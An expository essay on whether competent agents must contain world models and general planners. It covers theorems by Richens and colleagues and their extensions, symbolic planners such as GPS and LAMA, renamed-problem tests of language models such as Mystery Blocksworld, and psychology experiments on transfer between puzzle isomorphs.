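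The proof gives a method for inferring the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever turns on a green light with probability P, and a red light otherwise. An experimenter who doesn't know P gives the agent this goal: either press the left button and then get green on at most k of the next ten pulls, or press the right button and then get green on more than k of them. The agent can't influence the lights, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely result. The experimenter repeats this with different values of k. If P is 0.3, the chances of each result are as follows.

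| k | At most k greens | More than k greens | Best button | Buttons open to an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right | either |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left | either |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left | left |

A perfect agent switches to the left button at k = 3, and three greens in ten pulls gives an estimate of 0.3 for P. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the worse button as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. The experimenter only needs to see which button the agent presses first, and never has to watch the lever. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

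### How accurate the model is

Each pull adds two subgoals, one for getting to the lever and pulling it and one for the light, and the button adds one more. A question about N pulls therefore has depth 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate of a transition probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), goals of depth 51 (25 pulls) make the expression under the root 0.5/50 = 0.01, so the error is at most 0.1. An agent with δ = 0.5 needs goals of depth 101 for the same guarantee, and one with δ = 0.9 needs depth 501. So even an agent that does much worse than a perfect one must have a good model in its policy, provided it maintains that performance on very long goals.

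The method can miss rare events. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. A perfect agent answers every question about 25 pulls exactly as it would if the green light never came on. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of moderate length without knowing about an event that happens one time in a hundred.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 random steps to 10,000. All the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still fairly accurate, and at depth 50 the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But all these agents estimated the transition probabilities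 and planned with them, so the experiment tested whether the method can recover a model that the designers built in, not whether agents trained without one acquire it.

The result does avoid a weakness of the older *good regulator theorem*. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues explain that Conant and Ashby proved only that the best regulator follows a fixed rule, and counted the rule itself as a model. Even a rule that prescribes the same action in every state would qualify. The extracted probabilities are a model in a much stronger sense, since anyone who has them can simulate the environment.

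### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The theorem needs goals with more than one step. A second theorem in the same paper covers *myopic* agents, which care only about the immediate result of their first action. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its choices need not reveal how large any transition probability is. If it pulls a lever rather than a cord to get a green light, the lever is at least as likely to work, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, 0.02 and 0.01, or equal. The exact probabilities affect the best choice when a goal requires counting successes over many tries.

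The first theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, the proof works only if the failure rate is below 0.5. Otherwise, an agent could press each button half the time, succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and reveal nothing. The guarantee is also looser, allowing an error of about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for P = 0.5, 25 pulls and a perfect agent.

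Cifuentes also made the goals much simpler. A goal such as "at most 12 greens in 25 pulls" covers more than 16 million sequences of outcomes. In the new proof, the agent only has to choose between two sequences, such as green on each of the next r pulls or red on each of the next s, and its choices still reveal the probabilities.

In the extension to hidden states, an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to it, so that it never finds out where it is. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which concern the real states, whether or not the agent can see them, and set no time limit. The agent can therefore press a button and then wander at random, and it will eventually make all its pulls. It only has to reason at the first step, where it works out which outcome is more likely. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that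 sees the same thing everywhere could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the result false.

### A world model without a planner

This wandering agent shows that an agent can have a world model without being able to plan. Suppose its designers have stored the best first move for each of these either-or questions, and it moves at random afterwards. It does as well on them as any agent could, and an experimenter could extract a complete model of the environment from its answers. But if it had to get from one corner of the five-by-five delivery floor to the opposite corner in eight moves, it would have about one chance in a thousand, because only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves do this. The main theorem, as Richens and colleagues state it, also assumes competence at goals like this one, which this agent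 lacks. But the proof never uses those goals, so the policy would contain the model even without competence at them.

An agent could pass the full test without planning as it goes. Someone could, in principle, work out the best action for every history and every goal and store the results in a vast table. The table would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the proof's method would extract a world model from it. The method takes only the agent's choices as input, so it returns the same model for any two agents that choose alike. *Behavior versus structure*, a wiki page on the agent-structure problem, illustrates this with quicksort and bubblesort, two procedures for putting a list in order. They return the same list by different steps, so no one could tell from the sorted lists which procedure produced them.

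Richens and colleagues make the same reservation. They proved that the policy encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. This matters for their conclusion that no "model-free" route leads to general agents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representations, because a robot can sense the world directly instead of consulting a model of it. The theorem is a good argument against trying to build a general agent that does not learn how its environment works, but it does not show that a general agent must consult an explicit representation of what it has learned in order to act.

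Poor performance on long goals is not evidence that an agent lacks a world model either. The agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, in which case its failures will violate the theorem's assumptions.

### Many goals in one environment

In these theorems, "general" means that the agent can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The number of goals matters, because an agent that can pursue only one may know rather little about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that the best policy for a single goal reveals an amount of information equal to the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For a floor of 25 squares and four moves, that is 50 bits, the content of 50 yes-or-no answers. Describing where each of the 100 combinations of square and move leads would take about 464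 bits if each could lead to any square.

But however many goals an agent can achieve on one floor, we can't infer from that how it will do on another. If we treated the whole world as a single environment, since chess and laboratory work both happen in it, the theorem would apply only to agents that already succeed at long goals throughout that world, including laboratory ones. We therefore can't use it to predict an agent's laboratory performance from its chess, because it assumes the laboratory success we want to predict.

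Within a single environment, the theorem does give some support for predicting transfer. Its proof requires competence at only a small set of simple goals, and the model this competence implies would be enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any other goal in that environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain why AI systems acquire abilities they were not trained to have. However, transfer also requires that the agent can use this information for new goals, which the wandering agent cannot do.

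In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model. Suppose a gauge's reading and the pressure in a tank always change together. An agent can achieve any goal in this environment without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody breaks the gauge. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

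### The best case for inferring structure

People who infer structure from competence can appeal to Soares's point that a lookup table soon grows too large for any memory. The environment in the DeepMind experiment had only 20 states and five actions, which makes 100 state-action pairs. Any set of these pairs can be the target of a goal, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ targets, or about 10³⁰, even without counting goals that combine several subgoals. An agent that does well on all of them must calculate its answers from something much smaller, and the obvious candidate is a single store of information about how the environment works. On this view, the theorem establishes what information the agent has, and the agent's limited size explains why it must keep that information in a reusable form.

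Recent proofs strengthen this case by starting from more realistic evidence. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average over a set of tests. The agent may act at random and see only part of its environment. The tests are bets on what will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the agent seeing the same thing, but an event is 75 per cent likely after one and 25 per cent likely after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish them must bet the same way after both, so on average it wins a third less often than it could have. An agent that falls short by less than this must distinguish the two in its memory.

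*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for several environments. For example, two buildings might have identical-looking forks where the correct turn in one is the wrong turn in the other, and nobody tells the agent which building it is in. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in both, the contents of its memory at the fork must differ between them. If it always reaches the fork, rewards aren't discounted for delay, and its score in each building falls short of the best possible by a tenth of what a wrong turn would lose, the two distributions of memory contents must be at least 0.8 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Unlike the theorem about a single environment, this one concerns what has to be inside the agent. It also shows that an agent competent across domains must keep some things separate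 as well as reuse others.

Nayebi goes further and predicts that capable systems will come to have similar internal organisation. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither memory makes any distinction that the tests don't require, then the two memories match apart from the labels on their contents. This is the closest any of these results comes to an inference from shared function to shared structure. But a large trained network may well violate the assumption that its memory contains nothing extra. Even when the assumption holds for both agents, their memories only have to sort histories in the same way, and the agents could still use entirely different methods to choose their actions.

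Nayebi also derives what he calls informational modularity. If the tests come in separate groups, say chess and chemistry, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each group requires. A single memory that mixes the two subjects could do this as well as two separate ones, so the result doesn't show whether the agent has separate parts for the two subjects or one part that serves both. Such proofs also can't show anything beyond the tests, since, as Nayebi points out, an agent need not make distinctions that no test rewards.

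This leaves the argument from size, which rules out tables but not compact rules such as keeping to the left-hand wall. That rule would not work for all 10³⁰ goals, but nobody has tested a real system on anything like that range. A set of moderately general rules might account for success on the tests people run. Altair's team hoped for the kind of proof that would rule out this explanation, by showing that only a searching system can be both small enough and good enough.

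Even a system that does search may have no separate world model or planner. A commenter on Wentworth's conjecture described an agent that starts with a rough plan, repeatedly samples ways the world might be, and adjusts the plan a little each time. With enough computation it ends up with the same plan as an agent that first builds a model and then searches it, but it never stores a model that sums up its beliefs. Building the model once may well be more efficient, which could lead training to favour that design. Researchers have since found plans inside some game-playing networks, but only by examining the networks' internal activity.

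## Symbolic planners and language models on renamed problems

People wrote the programs behind some planning systems, so we can read the mechanism in the code instead of inferring it from behaviour. These systems show that one mechanism can plan in many unrelated domains.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. Its method was *means-ends analysis*. The program finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then picks an operator (an action the domain allows) that reduces differences of that kind. If the conditions for using the operator don't hold yet, the program makes meeting them a subgoal and works on it in the same way.

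Blocksworld is a standard test domain in AI in which a hand moves blocks around on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. In one example problem, block C is on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B.

| Goal or subgoal | Operator that achieves it | Condition that doesn't hold yet |
|---|---|---|
| A is on B | stack A on B | the hand is holding A |
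| the hand is holding A | pick up A | nothing is on A |
| nothing is on A | lift C off A | none |

The program can now lift C, but holding C fills the hand, which must be empty to pick up A. This is a new difference, and the program removes it by putting C on the table. It then picks up A and stacks it on B, completing a four-action plan. Moving C is a clear case of subgoaling because C does not appear in the goal.

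*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists five things that the General Problem Solver (GPS) needs before it can start. The table gives them for the blocks domain and for a second domain, in which a truck must take a parcel from Paris to London.

| What people supply | Blocks | Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the goal, or a test for it | A is on B | the parcel is in London |
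| Terms for describing states | on, holding, hand empty | in a city, in the truck |
| Operators and their conditions | lift, put down, pick up, stack | load, drive, unload |
| Differences and tests for them | a block is covered; the hand is full | the parcel is in the wrong city |
| Connections between differences and operators | covered block: lift off what is on it | wrong city: drive |

The rest of GPS was general and used the same code in both domains to compare states, choose operators, set subgoals and return to the original goal. But much of the skill is in the last row of the table, because whoever wrote that driving is the way to fix being in the wrong city had already done some of the planning.

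A general method has the same faults in every domain, as with the route-finding code shared by the warehouse robot and the game character. Suppose the blocks start as before, but the goal is now to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions: lift C and put it down, pick up B and stack it on C, then pick up A and stack it on B. A program that works on one part of the goal at a time, and redoes any part it has undone, takes ten actions if it tries to get A on B first and fourteen if it tries to get B on C first. A decorating program that used the same method might paint the ladder first and then need the ladder to paint the ceiling.

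### Planners that read the rules

Later planners take a description in a formal language, usually PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). One file lists the kinds of fact that can hold in the domain and the actions, with the conditions and effects of each. Another lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Since the description includes the effects of every action, the planner can calculate which actions bear on which goals, so nobody has to connect differences with operators for it.

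Many planners guide their search by estimating how far each state is from the goal, often by pretending that actions never undo anything. In the first blocks problem, lifting C off A, picking up A and stacking it take one action each, so the estimate is three. The real plan has a fourth action, putting C down, which the estimate omits because the hand still counts as empty after lifting C.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested how well such an estimate ranks problems by the length of their shortest plans. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect ordering) was 0.89 in Blocksworld, 0.98 in a delivery domain and 0.92 in a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names. A neural network they designed for the same purpose and trained on three other domains averaged 0.40. All the problems had solutions of at most twelve actions, so the figures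 may not hold for much longer plans. Within that range, a formula with no information about blocks or trucks works well for both.

LAMA, a common baseline planner, computes *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan. In the blocks problem, holding A is a landmark. LAMA treats these landmarks as subgoals, and it can do this in any domain that can be described in PDDL.

### Taking the names away

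In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, and then taking the names as evidence of those abilities. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested that a programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should call it G0034 instead, and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. GPS was one of his examples, and he thought it should have been called something like "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

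The same applies to a routine called SET_SUBGOAL, which might only read the next line of a prewritten list. With GPS, we can check by reading the routines. Nobody wrote the routines inside a language model, and the words "my subgoal is to clear block A" in its output are weak evidence about the process that produced the plan.

The renaming test removes suggestive names from the problems given to a program, whereas McDermott wanted to keep such names from the people judging it. Testers write *isomorphs*, problems with the same states, moves and goal under different names. The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) includes its formal description.

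| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up, put down | attack, succumb |
| stack, lift off | overcome, feast |
| nothing is on the block | province |
| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand is holding the block | pain |
| one block is on another | craves |

The four-action plan from earlier becomes feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from B. LAMA would find it just as easily. Names can affect such a planner only when it breaks ties, for instance by trying equally promising actions in alphabetical order. So a system that fails far more often on the renamed problem, or takes much longer on it, is using something besides the problem's structure.

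Testing a system on renamed problems does not settle whether it has a general planner. The system might fail the test but plan well once it has worked out what each word does. It might also pass with a method that works only for stacking blocks, if it can recognise a block-stacking problem from its rules.

### How the gap has changed

*PlanBench* (2022) turned the test into a standard set of problems. GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain Blocksworld problems, but only 26 of 600 when the names were misleading words and 12 of 600 when they were random strings. *PlanBench* attributed the earlier successes to pattern matching, because reasoning should still have worked after the names changed.

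Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a response to Mystery Blocksworld from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that contains no plan because a safety filter stopped the model. The filter had rated the probability of dangerous content as medium, presumably because the problem repeatedly uses words like "attack" and "pain".

The next large change came with reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the Mystery versions, all with three to five blocks and needing at most 16 steps. The length of o1-preview's reasoning on Blocksworld problems did not track the number of states a search would have to examine, which suggests that it was not running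 an ordinary search.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the test much harder in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They wrote 45 new problems in each of eight domains from an international planning competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than a thousand steps. The models worked without tools, and a later revision added models from 2026. The planners had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory for each problem. The renamed version replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to the planners.

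| System | Solved with plain names, of 360 | Solved with random names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

GPT-5 matches LAMA on plain problems but solves a quarter fewer renamed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in this comparison, solves only 6 per cent fewer problems when they are renamed, and still solves 27 more than LAMA. However, it wrote considerably more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. All the models also use far more computing power than the planners, which solve many of the problems within seconds on a single processor.

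Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified the original domain from the rules alone. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and two other domains, and never in the remaining four. Renaming lowered its score by seven problems in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its good scores on renamed problems came from remembered solutions, it should have lost much more in the domains it did not recognise. Differences of a few problems in a single domain mean little, because Gemini solved four more delivery problems with random names than with plain ones.

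A general mechanism can be much better suited to some domains than to others, so uneven scores may not reflect separate mechanisms. LAMA runs the same code in all eight domains, yet it solved all 45 problems about operating a lift and only 10 of 45 about painting floor tiles. From these scores alone, we might have guessed that it had a good lift module and a poor painting module. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners, where LAMA solved 15, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34.

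### Weak translation or no planner

Two main explanations could account for why a language model does worse on renamed problems. The model may have no general planner and rely on remembered solutions, which the familiar words call up. Or it may have a general planner but do a bad job of translating the unfamiliar description into a form the planner can use.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a short draft post, states a strong form of the first idea, that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Its example is "chmess", which is chess with the rules slightly changed. People might be a little better at chess than at chmess, but a typical model would be far better at chess. The theory's prediction for renamed problems depends on what counts as similar. If similar tasks must share their names, Gemini's 134 successes in domains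 it did not recognise are strong evidence against the theory. If a shared structure is enough, the theory can accommodate them, but the model then has to match structures across entirely different names, which takes much more than looking up an entry in a table.

The choice of names strongly affects some models' accuracy, which favours the translation account. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 300 four-block puzzles. The model solved 96 per cent of the plain versions, but its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent across 15 ways of renaming them. Accuracy fell most when the new names told a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting or a legal case, and less when they were unrelated abstract words. So part of the difficulty seems to be interference from the words' normal meanings.

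When one renamed version of Blocksworld used random strings as names, QwQ still identified the puzzles as Blocksworld and solved them with much less reasoning, probably because its training data included a similar version. Testers who rename a problem to make it unfamiliar can therefore accidentally choose names that resemble the training data.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tracked how the network represents the renamed actions. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a language model produces a vector, a list of numbers. As the reasoning went on, the vectors for "attack" in one disguise became more like those for the corresponding action in the other disguises. This levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically around when the model moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them. We would expect this pattern from a system that translates first and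 plans afterwards.

But translation doesn't seem to account for all the extra work. QwQ used about 3,600 tokens on average for a plain puzzle. If it spent 7,000 tokens learning the new vocabulary and then planned as usual, it would use about 10,600. Its average on the original disguise was about 16,000. Failed attempts may have raised this average, but the planning itself also appears to take longer under strange names.

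An intervention by Kharlapenko and colleagues is better evidence than these timings. They took the vectors for each action from late in successful solutions, averaged them over all the renamings, and mixed them into the model's activations early in its attempts at other puzzles. Accuracy rose, by as much as ten percentage points for some renamings. The averaged vectors helped more than vectors from the puzzle's own renaming, so they probably represent what an action does rather than its name. In the early layers even random vectors helped, apparently because they weakened the misleading meanings of the new names.

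These gains are small beside a fall from 96 per cent to about a third. They are also hard to interpret, as in every experiment of this kind, because helping the model see that "attack" means "pick up" both improves its translation and turns the puzzle back into familiar Blocksworld. A model that had only memorized recipes for stacking blocks would benefit too. To tell whether a gain came from better translation or from recall, a tester would have to explain the vocabulary of a domain that has no familiar original.

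The kinds of mistakes models make also don't show whether a model is planning with misunderstood rules or only imitating the look of a plan. When Debnath and colleagues renamed everything in 40 Blocksworld problems, the older model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 16 instead of 27. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions whose conditions did not hold, and either kind of system would make those errors.

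Another approach is to have the model translate the problem and leave the search to a separate planner. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a model turns images of a scene into symbolic facts, and a classical planner uses them to find a plan. This did much better in every domain tested than having the model plan directly. The model translated well enough for the planner to succeed, so its own planning was the weak part. However, the model was small, and the problems used ordinary words, not renamed ones.

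*EvoPlan* (2026) reports that language models that planned directly solved none of the renamed problems. Its evolutionary planning method, built around the open model Qwen3-32B, solved 74 per cent of the problems with misleading words and 79 per cent of those with gibberish, compared with 99.7 per cent of the plain ones. The method made up most of the difference, but renaming still lowered the success rate. For models of this size, both accounts are probably partly right.

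Meaningless names don't always make language models worse at planning. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) had models write a Python program for each domain that could solve any problem in it. The programs were sometimes better when the description used symbols such as "p2 o1 o3" in place of "at dog kitchen", so in that setting the models must have worked largely from the rules. People also take far longer to solve the same puzzle when it is described in some ways than in others, so a drop in performance after renaming can't by itself show that a system lacks a general planner.

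Even if weak translation explained the whole gap, it would still limit what we could predict from a model's planning skill. Simon observed that much of the effort of solving a problem goes into structuring it, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. These tests supply the structure in a file that lists every action and its effects. Someone planning work in a laboratory, or trying to get past a guard who has locked the only door, has no such file. A system that searches well but translates badly would do poorly in both cases, and an observer would see only poor planning.

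Simon and Newell rejected the stronger claim that structuring a problem is all there is to solving it. If it were, only the first of a series of similar problems would be hard, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. By the same reasoning, if a language model struggles with Mystery Blocksworld only because of the vocabulary, it should do nearly as well as on plain Blocksworld after solving a few Mystery problems in the same conversation.

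### Recipes for single domains

Gemini's written reasoning for Blocksworld often follows a well-known method of putting every block on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method needs almost no looking ahead, and it produces the six-action plan that means-ends analysis missed. It works with any names, as long as the model can tell which action is which. So a system could pass the renaming test in Blocksworld using a method that doesn't help anywhere else.

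Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, built systems of this kind. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, from scratch to carry out single steps of a planning procedure. Ordinary software keeps a list of instructions and passes them to the network one at a time. The network returns any actions to take, new instructions for the list, and a number that indicates which instruction comes next. Its input never includes the whole history, so the input stays about the same size however long the plan becomes.

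Each domain had its own procedure and its own training. In Blocksworld, the procedure was to take the stacks apart and then rebuild. In the pancake puzzle, the only move is to flip some number of pancakes at the top of a stack, and the procedure was to bring the largest unsorted pancake to the top and then flip it into place. In the third domain, the Tower of Hanoi, the task is to move a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move five disks, the procedure first moves the top four to the spare peg, then the largest to its target peg, and then the four on top of it. The four-disk moves are subgoals, which the network writes as new instructions.

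Within a domain, the network generalised very well to new problems no larger than those in training. With 500 examples at each size from 5 to 40, it solved every Blocksworld and pancake problem in a test of 50 per size. With 30 examples per size, its results were almost perfect except at the largest sizes. With five, it solved none of the problems with 40 blocks or pancakes.

Futuhi and Sturtevant then tested the network on all 40,320 orderings of eight pancakes, and it failed only on the stack that was already sorted. It flipped the smallest pancake twice, which changed nothing, and stopped. It had never seen a sorted stack in training, so it had learned to carry out the next step but not to check whether one was needed. GPS would not have made this mistake, because it starts by comparing the current state with the goal.

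In the Tower of Hanoi, the network's success rate fell from 92 per cent to 41 per cent as the share of steps missing from its training rose from 5 to 50 per cent. Most errors were in arithmetic. When the network met a disk number or instruction number it had not seen before, it miscalculated which instruction came next. The network solved every problem when separate software did the arithmetic. It also solved every problem with up to 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, when the instructions formed a simple stack and the numbers were no longer needed. To someone who saw only the network's output, the arithmetic errors would have looked like an inability to plan.

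None of this skill carries over between domains, because someone has to write a procedure and train a network for each one. Futuhi and Sturtevant also tried depth-first search, a general method that follows one path to its end, then goes back and tries another. They tested it only on mazes, where the network failed in one of 450 searches. Qwen3.5-9B, a model about 778 times larger, completed none of its test searches in the same loop.

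The search method would work in Blocksworld too, but the network learned which moves are possible from examples of mazes, so it would need new examples to learn what a hand can do with blocks. LAMA would only need a new file describing the domain. In one sense, both systems use a general planner. But LAMA's success in mazes is a reason to expect it to handle a new domain once somebody has described it, while the network's success is only a reason to expect it to solve more mazes.

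## Transfer and planning experiments on people and animals

Psychologists gave people renamed puzzles decades before anyone tried this with language models. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon turned the three-disk Tower of Hanoi into stories about three monsters of different sizes, each wanting a globe that matches its size. In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to one another. A monster holding two globes may pass on only the larger, and no monster may pass a globe to one that already has a larger globe. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. If two globes are the same size, only the larger of the two monsters holding them may change its globe, and no monster may change its globe to the size of a larger monster's globe.

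Both are the Tower of Hanoi in disguise, although few people would guess it from the rules.

| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| a peg | a monster | a size of globe |
| a disk | a globe | a monster |
| the smallest disk | the largest globe | the largest monster |
| moving a disk to another peg | passing a globe to another monster | changing the size of a monster's globe |

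Each version of the Tower of Hanoi has 27 possible arrangements, connected by the same moves, so all three would be equally hard for a program that simply searched the arrangements, but they are not equally hard for people. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that Hayes and Simon's subjects took about twice as long on average to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider set of versions in 1985. People solved the ordinary puzzle with pegs and disks fastest, in about 1.8 minutes, and the slowest version took them 16 times as long, about 29.4 minutes.

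Changing the cover story alone does not cause such delays. When several psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a well-known river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, people took the same time to solve it and made the same pattern of moves. The two monster puzzles, however, use different kinds of moves.

### Memory and subgoals

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced the difficulty of these puzzles to what a solver must keep in mind while checking whether a move is legal. In Monster Move, people compare two globes quickly when one monster holds both. They are slower when two monsters hold one each, because they have to remember one globe's size while looking at the other. In Monster Change, they must imagine a globe at its new size and then compare that image with a real globe.

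These checks take a little longer in the harder puzzles, but far less than 16 times longer. People solve the puzzles in two phases, and nearly all the extra time in the hard versions goes into the first, when they move slowly, break rules, and end up as far from the goal as they started. In the last minute or so, they go almost straight to the solution, at much the same speed in every version.

In the second phase, people seem to set subgoals. Suppose the medium monster should get the medium globe but is holding the large one. Moving the large globe away is the subgoal, and giving the monster the medium globe is the goal it serves. Over a stretch of five moves, people's pauses were long, short, long, short, short, as if they planned and made two moves, planned and made two more, and then added the last. In the first phase, people in the same situation made the right pair of moves no more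 often than chance.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model to explain the change. Its working memory holds about five items. At first, one rule of Monster Move takes up three or four of them and one rule of Monster Change takes up four or five, which can leave no room for a subgoal. Whenever the model breaks a rule, it is shown the rule again and may learn to store it as a single item. It then has room to think two moves ahead. The psychologist John Anderson proposed a different reason for the two phases, that people could plan from the start but planning at first takes more effort than trying moves that seem to lead closer to the goal. *Thinking With a Mouse* gives the memory account some support, reporting that people who could manipulate a monster puzzle directly on a screen solved it in half the time of those using pencil and paper.

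On either account, the 16-to-1 ratio is compatible with a single human planning skill. People may have the same skill throughout but not use it until the rules stop filling up their memory or until planning becomes worth the effort. The similar speed in the second phase fits this idea but is weak evidence for it, because separate habits learned within each puzzle could also produce pairs of quick moves. The first phase matters more for predicting performance, since someone who easily sets subgoals with pegs and disks may spend 20 minutes on the monster puzzle without planning two moves ahead.

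### From one puzzle to the next

If people have one planning skill, we might expect practice on one puzzle to help with another. Stephen Reed, George Ernst and Ranan Banerji tested this in 1974 with two river-crossing puzzles. In the first, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where any missionaries are present. In the second, three married couples must cross, and no wife may be with other men unless her husband is there.

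If we treat husbands as missionaries and wives as cannibals, every legal position in the couples puzzle is also legal in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The reverse is not true, because any two missionaries may share a bank with any two cannibals, but two husbands may share a bank with two wives only if the four are two married couples. The puzzles are therefore similar but not isomorphic.

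People got better at a river-crossing puzzle when they repeated it. Practice on the version about married couples also helped with the version about missionaries, but only if the experimenters explained how the two corresponded. Practice in the reverse order didn't help. This makes sense because a solution for the couples translates directly into one for the missionaries, but a solution for the missionaries doesn't specify which wife should get into the boat.

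Exact isomorphs don't guarantee quick transfer either. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), people practised on a Move puzzle and then tried one of three Change puzzles. The practice didn't help on their first attempt, and clearly helped only on their third attempt.

People may fail to carry a skill over simply because they don't see that two problems are alike. In a classic experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, subjects read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus recount that the great majority did not think of the story,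 but about 75 per cent solved the problem after a general hint that the story might help, which suggests that they had stored it but failed to retrieve it.

Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that a solver first has to recall a useful earlier problem and then work out how its parts correspond to those of the new one. If a hint raises performance, recall was part of the difficulty, and most such experiments find that it was. What people recall often depends on superficial resemblance. Gentner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brian Ross taught people six principles of probability through stories, such as one about a drunk and his keys. He then gave them new problems whose stories resembled either the right example or a wrong one.

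Comparing examples can help people recall a relevant solution. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) had people compare three examples in detail before giving them a dissimilar problem. People then solved it without a hint, though in one experiment only about half succeeded. Even this may overstate the transfer, because people had spent an hour on problems with the same solution and may have guessed that the next one would have it too.

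Failure to see the likeness can't fully explain the monster puzzle results. In the 2000 experiment, what people reported understanding had no simple relation to how well they did on the new puzzle. Applying the new rules probably takes separate practice, as the memory account would predict.

Weak transfer is also poor evidence against a single planning skill. Adults have planned journeys, meals and arguments for years before they enter a laboratory. Even if they use one planner for everything, half an hour of monster puzzles may barely improve it, and most of what they learn may be specific to those puzzles. Strong transfer is ambiguous too, since people might carry over something narrower, such as a way of writing down positions. In the 1980s David Kieras and Susan Bovair wrote out people's procedures as lists of if-then rules and found that transfer between two tasks was proportional to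 the number of rules the tasks had in common. This supports a shared component in each case, but usually a specific one.

### Ravens with stones and tokens

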